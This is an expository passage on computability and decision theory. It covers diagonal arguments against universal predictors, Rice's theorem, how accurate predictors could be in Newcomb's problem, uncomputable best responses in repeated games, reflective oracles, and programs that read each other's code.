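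A potential game always has an equilibrium. In such a game, one function of everybody's acts rises by exactly as much as a player gains from switching, so a series of improvements must end at an equilibrium. It may take exponentially many steps, however, and finding such a stopping point is the typical problem of a class called PLS. Ahunbay and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that, in a potential game, finding a combination of acts in which no player's act is a worst response is PLS-complete for every *m* of at least 2, as is finding a pure Nash equilibrium.

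In certain games on networks, each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. Finding a pure Nash equilibrium in these games is still NP-complete, but there is always a combination of strategies in which no player chooses their worst response, and a randomised algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

The problem can also be easier if only some of the players have to play well. If a fraction α of the players must choose among the top fraction β of their acts, the problem is tractable for randomised algorithms when α is at most β and NP-hard when α is greater. It is tractable in the first case because, when all the players choose at random, on average at least a fraction β of them choose an act in their top fraction β. If each player has ten acts, for example, it is easy to find a combination in which 90 per cent of the players avoid their worst response, but NP-hard to find one in which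 11 per cent play their best.

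## Can a program predict what any other program will do?

A player in a game wants to know what the others will do, and Newcomb's predictor wants to know whether the chooser will take one box or two. If the other player or the chooser is a computer program, one can often find out by examining the program. But a short proof shows that no single method works for every program.

### An agent that does the opposite

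Suppose someone sells a universal predictor, a program that receives the text of any other program and the input that program is about to get. The predictor always ends by printing "left" or "right". The seller claims that this answer is correct whenever the other program goes left or right.

A buyer can then write an agent that receives the text of a program and follows two steps:

1. Run the predictor to find out what that program would do if its input were its own text.
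2. If the predictor prints "left", go right. If it prints "right", go left.

Now the buyer gives the agent its own text as input. In step 1, the predictor must forecast what the agent will do with that input. If the predictor prints "left", the agent goes right, and if it prints "right", the agent goes left, so the forecast is wrong either way. The argument does not depend on how the predictor works, so any predictor that anyone could offer for sale will get some agent wrong.

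This is the diagonal agent. It is named after the diagonal of a table that lists the programs in numbered order, with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. The entries are the predictor's forecasts.

| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **left** | right | right |
| Program 2 | right | **right** | left |
| Program 3 | left | left | **left** |
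| Diagonal agent | right | left | right |

The diagonal agent reverses the entries in bold. It differs from the forecast for program 1 in the first column, from the forecast for program 2 in the second, and so on. But the diagonal agent is also a program, so it has its own row and column in the full table, and the forecast where they meet is wrong.

A second predictor can predict this agent by running it and reporting what it chooses. The second predictor has a diagonal agent of its own, which a third can predict. An agent is therefore unpredictable only relative to a particular predictor, and no agent that reaches a choice is unpredictable to every predictor.

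The proof assumes that the predictor always answers. A predictor that is allowed not to answer can avoid errors by running the other program until it goes left or right and then printing the result. But it prints nothing about programs that run forever. These include its own diagonal agent, because the agent runs the predictor, which runs the agent, and so on without end.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

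If a program could solve the halting problem, a predictor could use it to check whether an agent ever stops. If the agent does stop, the predictor would run it and report the result, and otherwise it would print "left". This predictor would always answer, and it would be right about every program that goes left or right. But the diagonal agent shows that no such predictor exists, so no program solves the halting problem.

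Henry Rice published a much more general result in 1953, now called Rice's theorem. It concerns properties that depend on what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program has it. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is one such property.

Suppose a tester could determine whether any given program takes one box. Someone who wants to know whether program *M* stops on input *w* could then write a new program with two instructions: run *M* on *w*, then take one box. The new program takes one box if *M* stops, and otherwise runs forever without taking a box. Testing it would therefore reveal whether *M* stops on *w*. No tester can do that for every *M* and *w*, so the supposed tester cannot exist. The same argument works for other properties if "take one box" is replaced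 with a program that has the property. If a program that runs forever already has the property, the replacement is a program that lacks it, and the argument shows that no tester can detect the property's absence.

The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, or facts about its running time. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps.

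### Prediction against the clock

A limit on running time makes prediction possible. If an agent always stops within a million steps, a predictor can simulate it for that long and report the result. Simulation takes extra steps because the simulating program has to keep track of the other program's instructions and memory. If it takes ten steps to simulate one, a predictor needs a limit of about ten million steps to handle any agent whose limit is a million.

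But a predictor with a fixed limit on its steps is easy to beat. If it always answers within ten million steps, an agent with slightly more than 100 million steps can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. A predictor with slightly more than a billion steps can predict that agent, but an agent with even more steps can defy that predictor.

In theory, a program can predict others with only slightly more computing time than they use. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that a program taking *n* to the power 2.0001 steps, where *n* is the length of the input, can simulate every program that takes *n*² steps. The time hierarchy theorem rules out only simulations that take significantly fewer than *n*² steps. But these results describe how running time grows as inputs get longer. If simulating each step takes ten steps, the slightly higher power provides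 enough time only when *n* reaches a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros, so at ordinary input sizes the predictor needs ten times as many steps as the program it simulates.

A predictor may also have to learn from an agent's past choices without seeing its program. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, treats this as a game between a predictor and an evader, using sequences of 0s and 1s. For any given time limit, some predictor can learn to predict every evader that keeps within the limit, and some evader can learn to evade every predictor that does. Hibbard describes the game as an arms race in computing resources.

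Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) prove in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that no single predictor can always finish before the thing it predicts. They suppose that a universal computer, one that can run every program, can produce the output of any computation in less time than the original took. For any given output, the universal computer has a fastest program, which takes, say, 500 steps. If the supposition held for its own computations too, it could produce the same output in fewer than 500 steps, which contradicts the assumption that the 500-step program was the fastest.

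The paper adds that some short programs run for an enormous time before they stop. No computable formula based on a program's length gives an upper limit on that time, so a predictor cannot calculate how long to wait. Computation also has physical limits. Under a bound that the paper credits to Daniele Mundici, a computation of 10³⁰ steps that finishes in one second needs about 10²⁶ joules, roughly a quarter of the Sun's output in that second.

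Calude and colleagues suggest from this that prediction by algorithm is impossible even in a deterministic universe with computable laws. But their proof shows only that a machine cannot exceed its own best performance. A fast machine could still predict a slow one, and particular cases may allow shortcuts. For example, astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead in a moment because the motions of the Moon and planets are regular enough.

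### Can a deterministic chooser always escape?

Philosophers had argued about human versions of the diagonal agent since the 1960s. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven argued that a person determined to avoid prediction can succeed even if physics is deterministic. This person, the avoider, works out what the predictor will conclude and then does something else. If the predictor allows for this, the avoider can repeat the improved calculation. Complete data and perfect knowledge of the laws of nature don't help the predictor, because the avoider may have them as well.

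*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 2009), a reply that first appeared in 1966, questions whether the story is consistent. The story requires an avoider who is free to choose, wants above all to avoid prediction, and has enough data, reliable reasoning and enough time to finish calculating. The time requirement causes the trouble, because the predictor needs enough time too.

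Let *p* be the number of steps the predictor can take before its deadline, and *a* the number the avoider can take. For any *a*, some *p* is large enough for the predictor to finish, and for any *p*, some *a* is large enough for the avoider to repeat the predictor's calculation. But Scriven needs a single pair of values that is enough for both. Suppose each simulates the other, taking ten steps to simulate one. The predictor then needs *p* ≥ 10*a* and the avoider needs *a* ≥ 10*p*. Together these require *a* ≥ 100*a*, which no positive number satisfies.

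Scriven's story still fails if the predictor uses a cleverer method than simulation. If the avoider has time to repeat the predictor's calculation and defy the result, then the predictor did not have time to reach a correct answer, whatever method it used. So the avoider can escape any predictor whose calculation they can finish repeating, but that does not make them unpredictable in principle.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a person has free will in a strong sense only if they can think or compute fast enough to outperform potential predictors. This definition fits the mathematics, but it has the odd consequence that a person could lose their free will because someone else bought a faster computer.

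Rummens and Cuypers revived the dispute by distinguishing external predictors from embedded ones. In their example, a predictor must forecast how somebody will vote in a referendum. An external predictor is outside the universe, so its forecast cannot reach the voter. An embedded predictor is part of the same universe as the voter, and its forecast is a physical event that the voter may react to. In their view, determinism implies that an external predictor could foresee everything, but not that an embedded one could.

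Embedded predictors can do better if they hide their forecasts until the person they are predicting has acted. In Aaronson's example, Alice forecasts what Bob will do and seals the forecast in an envelope, which Bob opens after he has acted. She could also encrypt it and withhold the key until then. Bob cannot defy a forecast he hasn't seen, and if Alice is right every time, he will probably find this as disturbing as being told in advance. Aaronson therefore gives little weight to computational obstacles. Alice needs only somewhat more computing power than Bob, so the serious obstacle is gathering enough information about him.

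### Does unpredictability require uncomputable minds?

The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Calude and colleagues quote, argued that if the universe is deterministic and its laws are computable, a person could calculate what they were about to do and then do something else. To avoid this contradiction, he suggested that the laws are probably not computable. Gödel, according to notes of his conversation, thought that a complete theory of human behaviour might well exist. But a mischievous person who learned it could act to refute it, so he concluded that no mischievous person would ever learn it.

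The diagonal agent shows that computable laws lead to no such contradiction. This agent tries to predict its own next act by simulating itself, and then to do the opposite, but it never finishes the simulation. It is a deterministic program following computable rules, and it cannot refute those rules because it never obtains the forecast. If it gives up after an hour, it acts without a forecast.

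In *Uncomputability and free will*, Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) likewise look for freedom in what algorithms cannot compute. They prove by the diagonal argument that no algorithm predicts every agent's choices. Their second proof, from the halting problem, has a gap because it relies on constructing a program that prints 0 if another program stops and 1 if it does not, which nobody can do in general. The recipe that runs *M* first and then takes one box closes the gap, since it never has to report that *M* will not stop.

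They also suggest that free will is an uncomputable process with an "extra-physical" source, and that artificial intelligence therefore cannot simulate it. None of this follows from the proof. The diagonal agent has no uncomputable part, since it is only a few lines longer than the predictor it defeats. The proof shows that no algorithm can predict *every* agent, which does not imply that there is a particular agent no algorithm can predict.

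Their own model also allows an agent to be both free and predictable. Each agent has a natural inclination and a rational judgement, and a number α between 0 and 1 measures how far judgement prevails. For a saint, α is 1 and judgement always recommends the good, so the saint freely chooses the good every time, and a one-line program could predict those choices perfectly.

### Does Newcomb's problem assume a solution to the halting problem?

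These results have led to an objection to Newcomb's problem. The predictor has to predict what the chooser will do, and the chooser might follow any program. The predictor must therefore be able to predict any program, which would solve the halting problem. According to the objection, Newcomb's problem describes something impossible, so it is pointless to ask what a rational person would do in it.

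But the predictor only has to be right about the chooser it faces, or at most about the people who actually play, not about all possible programs. A program whose only instruction is "take one box" is easy to predict, and so are many longer ones. To use the theorem against the predictor, the objector has to show that the actual chooser is one of the difficult cases.

The obvious candidate for a program that a predictor can't predict is a diagonal agent, which works out what the predictor expects and does the opposite. A chooser in Newcomb's problem can be a diagonal agent only if they know the predictor's program and have time to run it. In the usual version of the problem, they don't have that knowledge, because the predictor's method is unspecified and the contents of the opaque box are hidden.

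A time limit removes undecidability. Suppose the chooser must decide within an hour or leave with nothing. A predictor with the chooser's program and a faster computer can run the program for as many steps as the chooser could complete in an hour and see whether it takes one box, takes two or reaches no decision. Newcomb's problem normally has no time limit, but adding one does not change the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory, so the puzzle does not depend on the possibility of endless deliberation.

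Without a time limit, the story can instead give the predictor a halting oracle. The predictor could use it to check whether the chooser's program ever stops and, if so, run the program to the end. This works for every ordinary program. If the chooser also has a halting oracle, the diagonal argument applies again, because the oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, not programs that consult it. As Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth note, a stronger oracle can answer questions about those programs, and there is always a stronger one above it.

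The standard Newcomb's problem is about what to do when facing a predictor with an advantage. Someone may still object that anyone thinking about it plays both chooser and predictor, improving one strategy and then the other with no limit on either, so the process never settles. But that is a different problem, in which neither side has an advantage, and its lack of a stable answer does not make the standard one incoherent.

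If the predictor simulates the chooser while the chooser simulates the predictor, neither finishes, because each is waiting for the other's result. They can sometimes avoid this by proving facts about each other's code instead of running it, a method that matters more when two programs play a game together.

The payoffs also discourage a chooser from being hard to predict. If the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only when it can establish that the chooser will take one box, a chooser who prevents it from doing so will find that box empty. An agent with enough computing power to simulate its predictor can lose money for a related reason.

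A chooser can also evade prediction by tossing a coin, which requires no computing. In Nozick's original version, the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the chooser will decide at random. Neal finds this rule unmotivated and compares it to a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. Random choices limit a predictor's accuracy, but its predictions can still be useful. For example, if half of all choosers take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, a predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80 per cent of the time.

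### When the chooser can see the prediction

The difficulty returns in another form if both boxes are transparent. The chooser can then see whether the million is there, and so knows the prediction before acting and can defy it without any simulation. If the chooser follows the rule "take both boxes if the million is there, and only the large box if it is not", either prediction will be false. A halting oracle would not help the predictor, because this is true however the prediction is calculated.

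With two possible predictions and two possible acts, there are four rules a chooser might follow.

| Chooser's rule | Act if the large box is full | Act if it is empty | Filling that makes the prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | One | One | Full |
| Always take both | Both | Both | Empty |
| Comply | One | Both | Either |
| Defy | Both | One | Neither |

A correct prediction here must be a fixed point, meaning that it remains correct after the chooser has seen it. The rule "defy" has no fixed point, while the rule "comply" has two, so either prediction is correct. Neal points out that the prediction causally affects the choice in these cases, unlike in the standard problem.

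The predictor may fully understand that the defiant chooser will do the opposite of what the box indicates, but it cannot express this by filling the box or leaving it empty. It could announce the chooser's whole rule instead of a single act, but a chooser who hears the announcement may change the rule.

One repair is to have the predictor put in the million if and only if the chooser *would* take the large box alone on seeing it full. Each rule in the table either meets this condition or fails it. Choosers who always take one box, or who comply, get $1,000,000. Those who always take both get $1,000. A defiant chooser finds the large box empty, takes it alone and gets nothing.

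Someone who knows how a predictor works can deduce what is in the opaque box before choosing. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, asks a game-show contestant only one question, which is whether the contestant is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant says yes. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives no further evidence about the contents, so under both evidential and causal decision theory, she should take both boxes.

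### How accurate could a real predictor be?

The mathematical results are about programs that get every case right. Newcomb's problem only needs a predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, and Neal works out how ordinary statistics could achieve this. The predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as education, height and country of birth, and finds out how often people in each category take one box.

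His first example has two categories.

| Category | Share of the population | Share of the category who take one box |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 55% |

Overall, 15 per cent of people take one box. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3 per cent of those who take one box and 89.4 per cent of those who take both. Newcomb's problem usually assumes equal accuracy for the two groups. The predictor can achieve this by forecasting one box for everyone in category B and for a random 13.9 per cent of category A. It then correctly predicts 77 per cent of each group.

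Another example, with three categories, reaches 70.7 per cent, and a more lopsided one reaches 94.1 per cent. In the lopsided example, a tenth of the population is in a category where 40 per cent take one box, and everyone else takes both. The predictor forecasts one box for 94.1 per cent of this category and for no one outside it. These forecasts are less impressive than they sound, because 60 per cent of the full boxes go to people who take both.

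Finer categories should improve accuracy, but they need more data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories, and reliable counts for all of them would take hundreds of millions of observations. Neal notes that a statistical model needs just 231 parameters if the attributes interact only in pairs.

To collect the data, the predictor would have to deceive test subjects into believing it was already accurate, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. Their choices may depend on the accuracy it claims, so it would have to try claiming different levels of accuracy until it found one it could achieve. Neal expects that such a level exists but treats this as an empirical matter.

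Neal finds some evidence in a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers, and 65 per cent took one box. The program did not exist, but the experimenters later found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70 per cent of those who took one box and 71 per cent of those who took both. Neal warns that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the experimenters chose and tested it on the same 40 people.

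Aaronson reports similar figures for simpler choices. Researchers have used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead, with about 60 per cent accuracy. Aaronson also wrote a program that guesses whether a user will next type G or H, based on patterns in what they have already typed. It regularly reached about 70 per cent accuracy without brain scans. He thinks that predicting choices a little better than chance has no bearing on free will, since everyone's behaviour is somewhat predictable.

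A predictor's average accuracy may not apply to a participant who knows something the predictor doesn't. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the participant knows that they belong to the 20 per cent of people the predictor does not track. Given Neal's assumptions about what the participant believed beforehand, they should put the chance of a correct prediction at only 56 per cent, which is still high enough for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box.

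Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes against a statistical predictor, and he supports this with a version of the problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose participants know that either 80 or 20 per cent of people take one box, and consider the two equally likely. The predictor knows which is true, and puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box if most people take one box, and in nobody's otherwise. A participant who regards themselves as typical and takes one box should then be 80 per cent confident that the million is there. By the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But whichever way the majority goes, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one.

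A defender of evidential decision theory can accept all this and still say that the chooser should act on the evidence their choice provides. But the example shows that a predictor can create the conflict between the two theories without examining the chooser.

### A copy of the chooser

Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy requires a simulation because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To predict these choices, the predictor would have to measure the person's brain in great detail and simulate the room around them as well as their thoughts.

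Physics may not allow anyone to predict a person perfectly. Quantum mechanics prevents perfect copying of an unknown physical state, so a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle. A rougher copy might be good enough, but that is an open empirical question, and Neal suspects that for some people the copy would often choose differently from the original. This obstacle does not apply to a program on an ordinary digital computer. Someone could copy the program exactly and run the copy on a faster machine, which would predict the original perfectly if both had the same closed environment.

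Aaronson reaches a similar view by noting that a choice can depend on many different things. You could choose between one box and two based on whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. To predict that choice reliably, a predictor would need access to that memory, and by the same reasoning to all your other memories. He therefore calls the prediction problem "you-complete", by analogy with NP-complete. Anyone who could solve it could answer every other question about how you would behave, and would in effect have a copy of you.

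This worst-case argument applies only to a predictor that must handle any method a person might use to choose. Few people decide by counting letters, so a predictor that is right nine times out of ten may not need anything like a copy.

If the predictor does use a copy, the recommendation of causal decision theory can change. Aaronson and Neal independently proposed that the chooser cannot then tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose the chooser gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about what the real person receives. Taking one box instead of two gains $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation and loses $1,000 if not. On average, it gains

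½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

so causal decision theory also recommends one box. This depends on the simulation being conscious and caring about the real person. Neal considers both reasonable, the second because the simulation's thoughts would be almost identical to the real person's. If the simulation cared only about itself, causal decision theory would again recommend two boxes.

The argument also depends on the predictor having to simulate the chooser's thoughts to predict the choice. The halting problem does not establish this, because it only rules out a method that works for every program. There may be a shortcut for predicting a particular chooser, as there is for predicting eclipses. If a predictor could reach 99.99 per cent accuracy without simulating anyone's thoughts, the chooser would have no reason to suspect that they were a simulation. Causal decision theory would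 then recommend taking both boxes, as it does against a predictor that uses statistics.

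## How can a program choose well when the other player is also a program?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already moved when the chooser acts. In most games, both players are still deciding, and each wants the best response to whatever the other will do. A program that can read and run the other player's program may still be unable to play that response, because in some games a player has a winning strategy, or a best response, that no program can carry out.

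### A winning strategy that no program can follow

In 1957 the logician Michael Rabin constructed a game that has no computable winning strategy. Its rules are computable, every play ends after finitely many moves, both players see all the moves, and chance plays no part. *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies* (1958) calls the result surprising, because classical theorems of Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann guarantee that a winning strategy exists.

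The halting problem leads to a game of this kind with only three moves:

1. Alice names a program.
2. Bob names a number of steps, *j*.
3. Alice names a larger number of steps, *k*.

Suppose Alice writes a program, Bob reads it and names a number *j*, and Alice then names a larger number *k*. Alice wins if her program stops at exactly step *k*, and otherwise Bob wins. A referee can decide who won by running the program for *k* steps. Bob can always win by naming the step at which the program stops, or any number if it never stops. But no program can always find Bob a winning number, because such a program would solve the halting problem. One could run Alice's program for *j* steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never stop.

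This can't happen in chess, because it has finitely many positions and a large enough table could list the best move in each. Here, Alice has infinitely many opening moves. A halting oracle would be enough to play Bob's side, but other games need stronger oracles. Blass (1972) proved that no single level in the hierarchy of ever stronger oracles is enough for every game with computable rules, although each such game has a winning strategy at some level.

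### An opponent with no computable best response

Repeating a small game forever also creates infinitely many positions. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, but two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 2 by cooperating. In the repeated version, both players see all the earlier moves, and each wants the highest average payoff in the long run. *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) proves that some programs for this game have a best response but no computable one. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen,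 2020) extends the result to almost all two-player games. A version of the 2020 paper's construction for the table above uses an opponent we can call the examiner.

1. The examiner divides the rounds into blocks of ten. The first round of block *n* is a test about program number *n* in a list of all programs. The question is whether that program, given its own number as input, stops with the output 0 or with some other output.
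2. The player answers by moving. Cooperating in the test round means "0", and defecting means "some other output".
3. The examiner does not have the answer yet. In every round, it runs the programs from past tests for a few more steps.
4. If one of them stops and its output shows that the player answered wrongly, the examiner defects in every later round. Until then it always cooperates.

If a program in a test never stops, either answer passes. A player who passes every test can defect in the other nine rounds of each block and collect 3 points in each. The test round brings at least 2 points, so the average is at least 2.9 points per round. After a wrong answer is discovered, the average is at most 1 point per round. The best response is therefore to cooperate in the test rounds where the correct answer is "0" and to defect in all other rounds.

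That rule is definite, but no program can follow it or pass all the tests in any other way. Given any program for the player, someone can write another program, again a diagonal agent, that simulates the game through the player's answer to the test about itself and then makes that answer wrong. It outputs 1 if the player answers "0", and 0 if the player answers "some other output". Every program that plays against the examiner therefore eventually fails a test and ends up with an average of at most 1.

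The examiner does not need much computing power to have this effect. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, found a polynomial-time opponent to which no program has even a nearly optimal response.

The examiner gets nothing in most rounds against a player who passes, so nobody may want that role. Dargaj and Simonsen solve this by holding the tests only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first thousand rounds then contain nine tests, and the tests' share of all rounds shrinks towards zero. In the other rounds both players cooperate, and the examiner responds to any defection by defecting forever. Both players average 2 points, and neither can do better by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The examiner's strategy is a program, but the partner's is not computable, so two programs could never be in this equilibrium together.

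Some opponents have no best response of any kind. Suppose a program defects until the player first defects, in round *t*, and from then on defects only in every (*t* + 1)th round. A player who defects from round *t* onwards averages (1 + 3*t*)/(*t* + 1) points, which is 2 for *t* = 1, 2.8 for *t* = 9 and 2.98 for *t* = 99. The rounds spent waiting don't affect the long-run average, so waiting one more round always raises it. More computing power would not produce a best response here, whereas a player with a halting oracle could respond perfectly to the examiner.

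### What restores a computable best response

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can run the opponent's program can work out its next move and beat it every round, so no response could be better. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, there is always a computable best response to a computable opponent in games like this, where the player can get the highest payoff in the table whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the player can get 3 from a cooperator but at most 1 from a defector, so an opponent can use the difference as a reward for passing tests. Every game with such a difference, and at least two acts for the player, has an opponent like the examiner.

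Some programs have no computable best response even when payoffs are discounted, so that early rounds count more than late ones. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proves this for a large class of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a program can get as close as it likes to the best possible payoff, because distant rounds hardly matter, as in discounted decision processes. It can try every sequence of its own moves for the first 100 rounds, say, against the opponent's program and play the best one. This search is finite, but with 2¹⁰⁰ sequences it is hopeless in practice.

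Limiting the opponent's memory helps more. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move, needs only two. If the player knows the automaton, the game is a fully observed Markov decision process with the same states as the automaton, and the player can find the best policy in polynomial time. Against tit for tat, always cooperating averages 2 points per round, alternating between the two moves averages 1.5, and always defecting averages 1.

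This method becomes impractical against many automata at once, a case that Itzhak Gilboa studied in 1988. Thirty opponents with two states each have over a billion combined states. Uncertainty about which automaton the opponent is using also makes the problem harder. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) shows that finding the best automaton to play against an uncertain opponent is not a polynomial problem in general, but becomes one if the number of automata the opponent might be using is known in advance.

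Every finite automaton has a best response that is also a finite automaton, but an automaton may be unable to carry out the general procedure for finding it. A full computer can carry out that procedure, but Nachbar and Zame's theorem shows that when the players are themselves full computers, there is still a gap between having a best response and being able to find it.

### The grain of truth

A player who cannot read the opponent's program has to learn from its moves. A Bayesian player starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be following, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the game goes on. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players of a repeated game who always choose a best response to their beliefs learn to predict each other, and end up playing approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. The result requires everyone's beliefs to contain a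 "grain of truth", which means roughly that each player must have given a positive probability to what the others are actually doing.

This condition is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing best responses to beliefs of the same kind, so the list must contain the best responses of players who use the list. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until a chosen round or until either player defects, and then defects forever. Someone who expects the other player to start defecting in round 50 may do best to start in round 49, and that strategy is also on the list. But no strategy on the list returns to cooperation after a defection, so a player with these beliefs would misjudge tit for tat.

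A list of all programs would be far more general, but the player itself would not be on it. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. No program can learn to predict every computable opponent in this game, because every program has a diagonal agent that defeats it. A player that can learn to predict all programs must therefore be more powerful than any program, so two such players would each be missing from the other's list.

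In 1997 John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games no list can meet four conditions together:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of two acts, lead to another strategy on the list.
- For every strategy that randomises, the list has one that does not, and whose every move the first might also have made.
- Each player always has a nearly best response on the list.

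### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) avoid this result in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* by using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as whether a program will go left with a probability above some number *p*. It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

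Random answers make the device possible. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will go left with a probability above one half, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. The oracle cannot always answer yes, because the program would then always go right, and it cannot always answer no, because the program would then always go left. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program goes left with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

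If a program might run forever, the oracle answers as if the program would go left or right with probabilities that add up to 1. Its answers therefore do not show whether the program stops, and Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles.

The list now consists of every strategy that a program can follow with access to the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why the list contains the best responses of players who use it. Such a player can estimate the value of each act to any desired precision, but if two acts have equal values, the player could calculate forever without finding out whether one is better. The player can settle the choice by asking the oracle one question. If the acts have values *V*₁ and *V*₂ between 0 and 1, the player writes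 a program that goes left with probability ½(1 + *V*₁ − *V*₂) and asks whether this probability is above one half. For values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes the first act. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but both acts are equally good.

This list fails Nachbar's third condition because it contains a strategy that, in round *t*, consults the oracle about program number *t* and does the opposite of what that program would do, so every deterministic strategy on the list differs from this one in some round. In matching pennies with heavily discounted future rounds, the players come close to showing each side of the coin half the time, as in the game's only equilibrium.

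Dean Foster and Peyton Young published another impossibility result in 2001 that tests how much this solution depends on exact ties. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. Two acts then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players do not randomise in matching pennies and cannot both predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs in their setting cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle's freedom in handling programs that run forever can make the values of two acts exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but it also means that the players' randomness depends on the oracle making those values equal.

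The oracle is not computable, but Leike and colleagues proved that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses about the oracle's behaviour that get closer and closer to the truth, although nobody can tell how close they are at any stage. The 2016 work was mainly about players who do not know the game. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they provide a solution for repeated games that the players know.

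In an unknown game, an ordinary Bayesian player may decide that experimenting is too dangerous and so never learn. A player can instead use Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting on it for a while, and then picking again. Some limit-computable strategies based on Thompson sampling work in every computable game, meaning that for any chosen distance, the probability that each player is within that distance of a best response tends to 1.

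The weak point is that all the players must use the same oracle. Many different reflective oracles exist, and a player's list may not include players who use a different one. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify, and tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Also, nobody can play a real game with a limit-computable strategy, because the player cannot tell at any stage whether the calculation has reached its final answer.

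### Programs that read each other

Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma once by submitting programs. Each program receives the other's text and then cooperates or defects. If each tries to simulate the other before moving, neither ever moves, just as when a predictor and a chooser simulate each other.

Moshe Tennenholtz found a way around this in 2004 that doesn't require prediction. His program compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies cooperate and get 2 points each. If one person submits a different program, the original defects and that person gets at most 1. Neither person can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz called the pair a program equilibrium. He also proved that, in any game, this method can produce every combination of payoffs that the players could reach with independent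 strategies, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure against opponents trying to minimize their payoff.

Comparing two texts takes almost no computing, but the method is fragile because people must agree on the exact text in advance. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect. The same happens if one person writes the program in Python and the other in C++.

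### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more tolerant program bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on the exact text of the opponent's code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied idealised versions of such programs in 2014, with no limit on proof length.

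When FairBot plays against its own copy, the two programs cooperate. Each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

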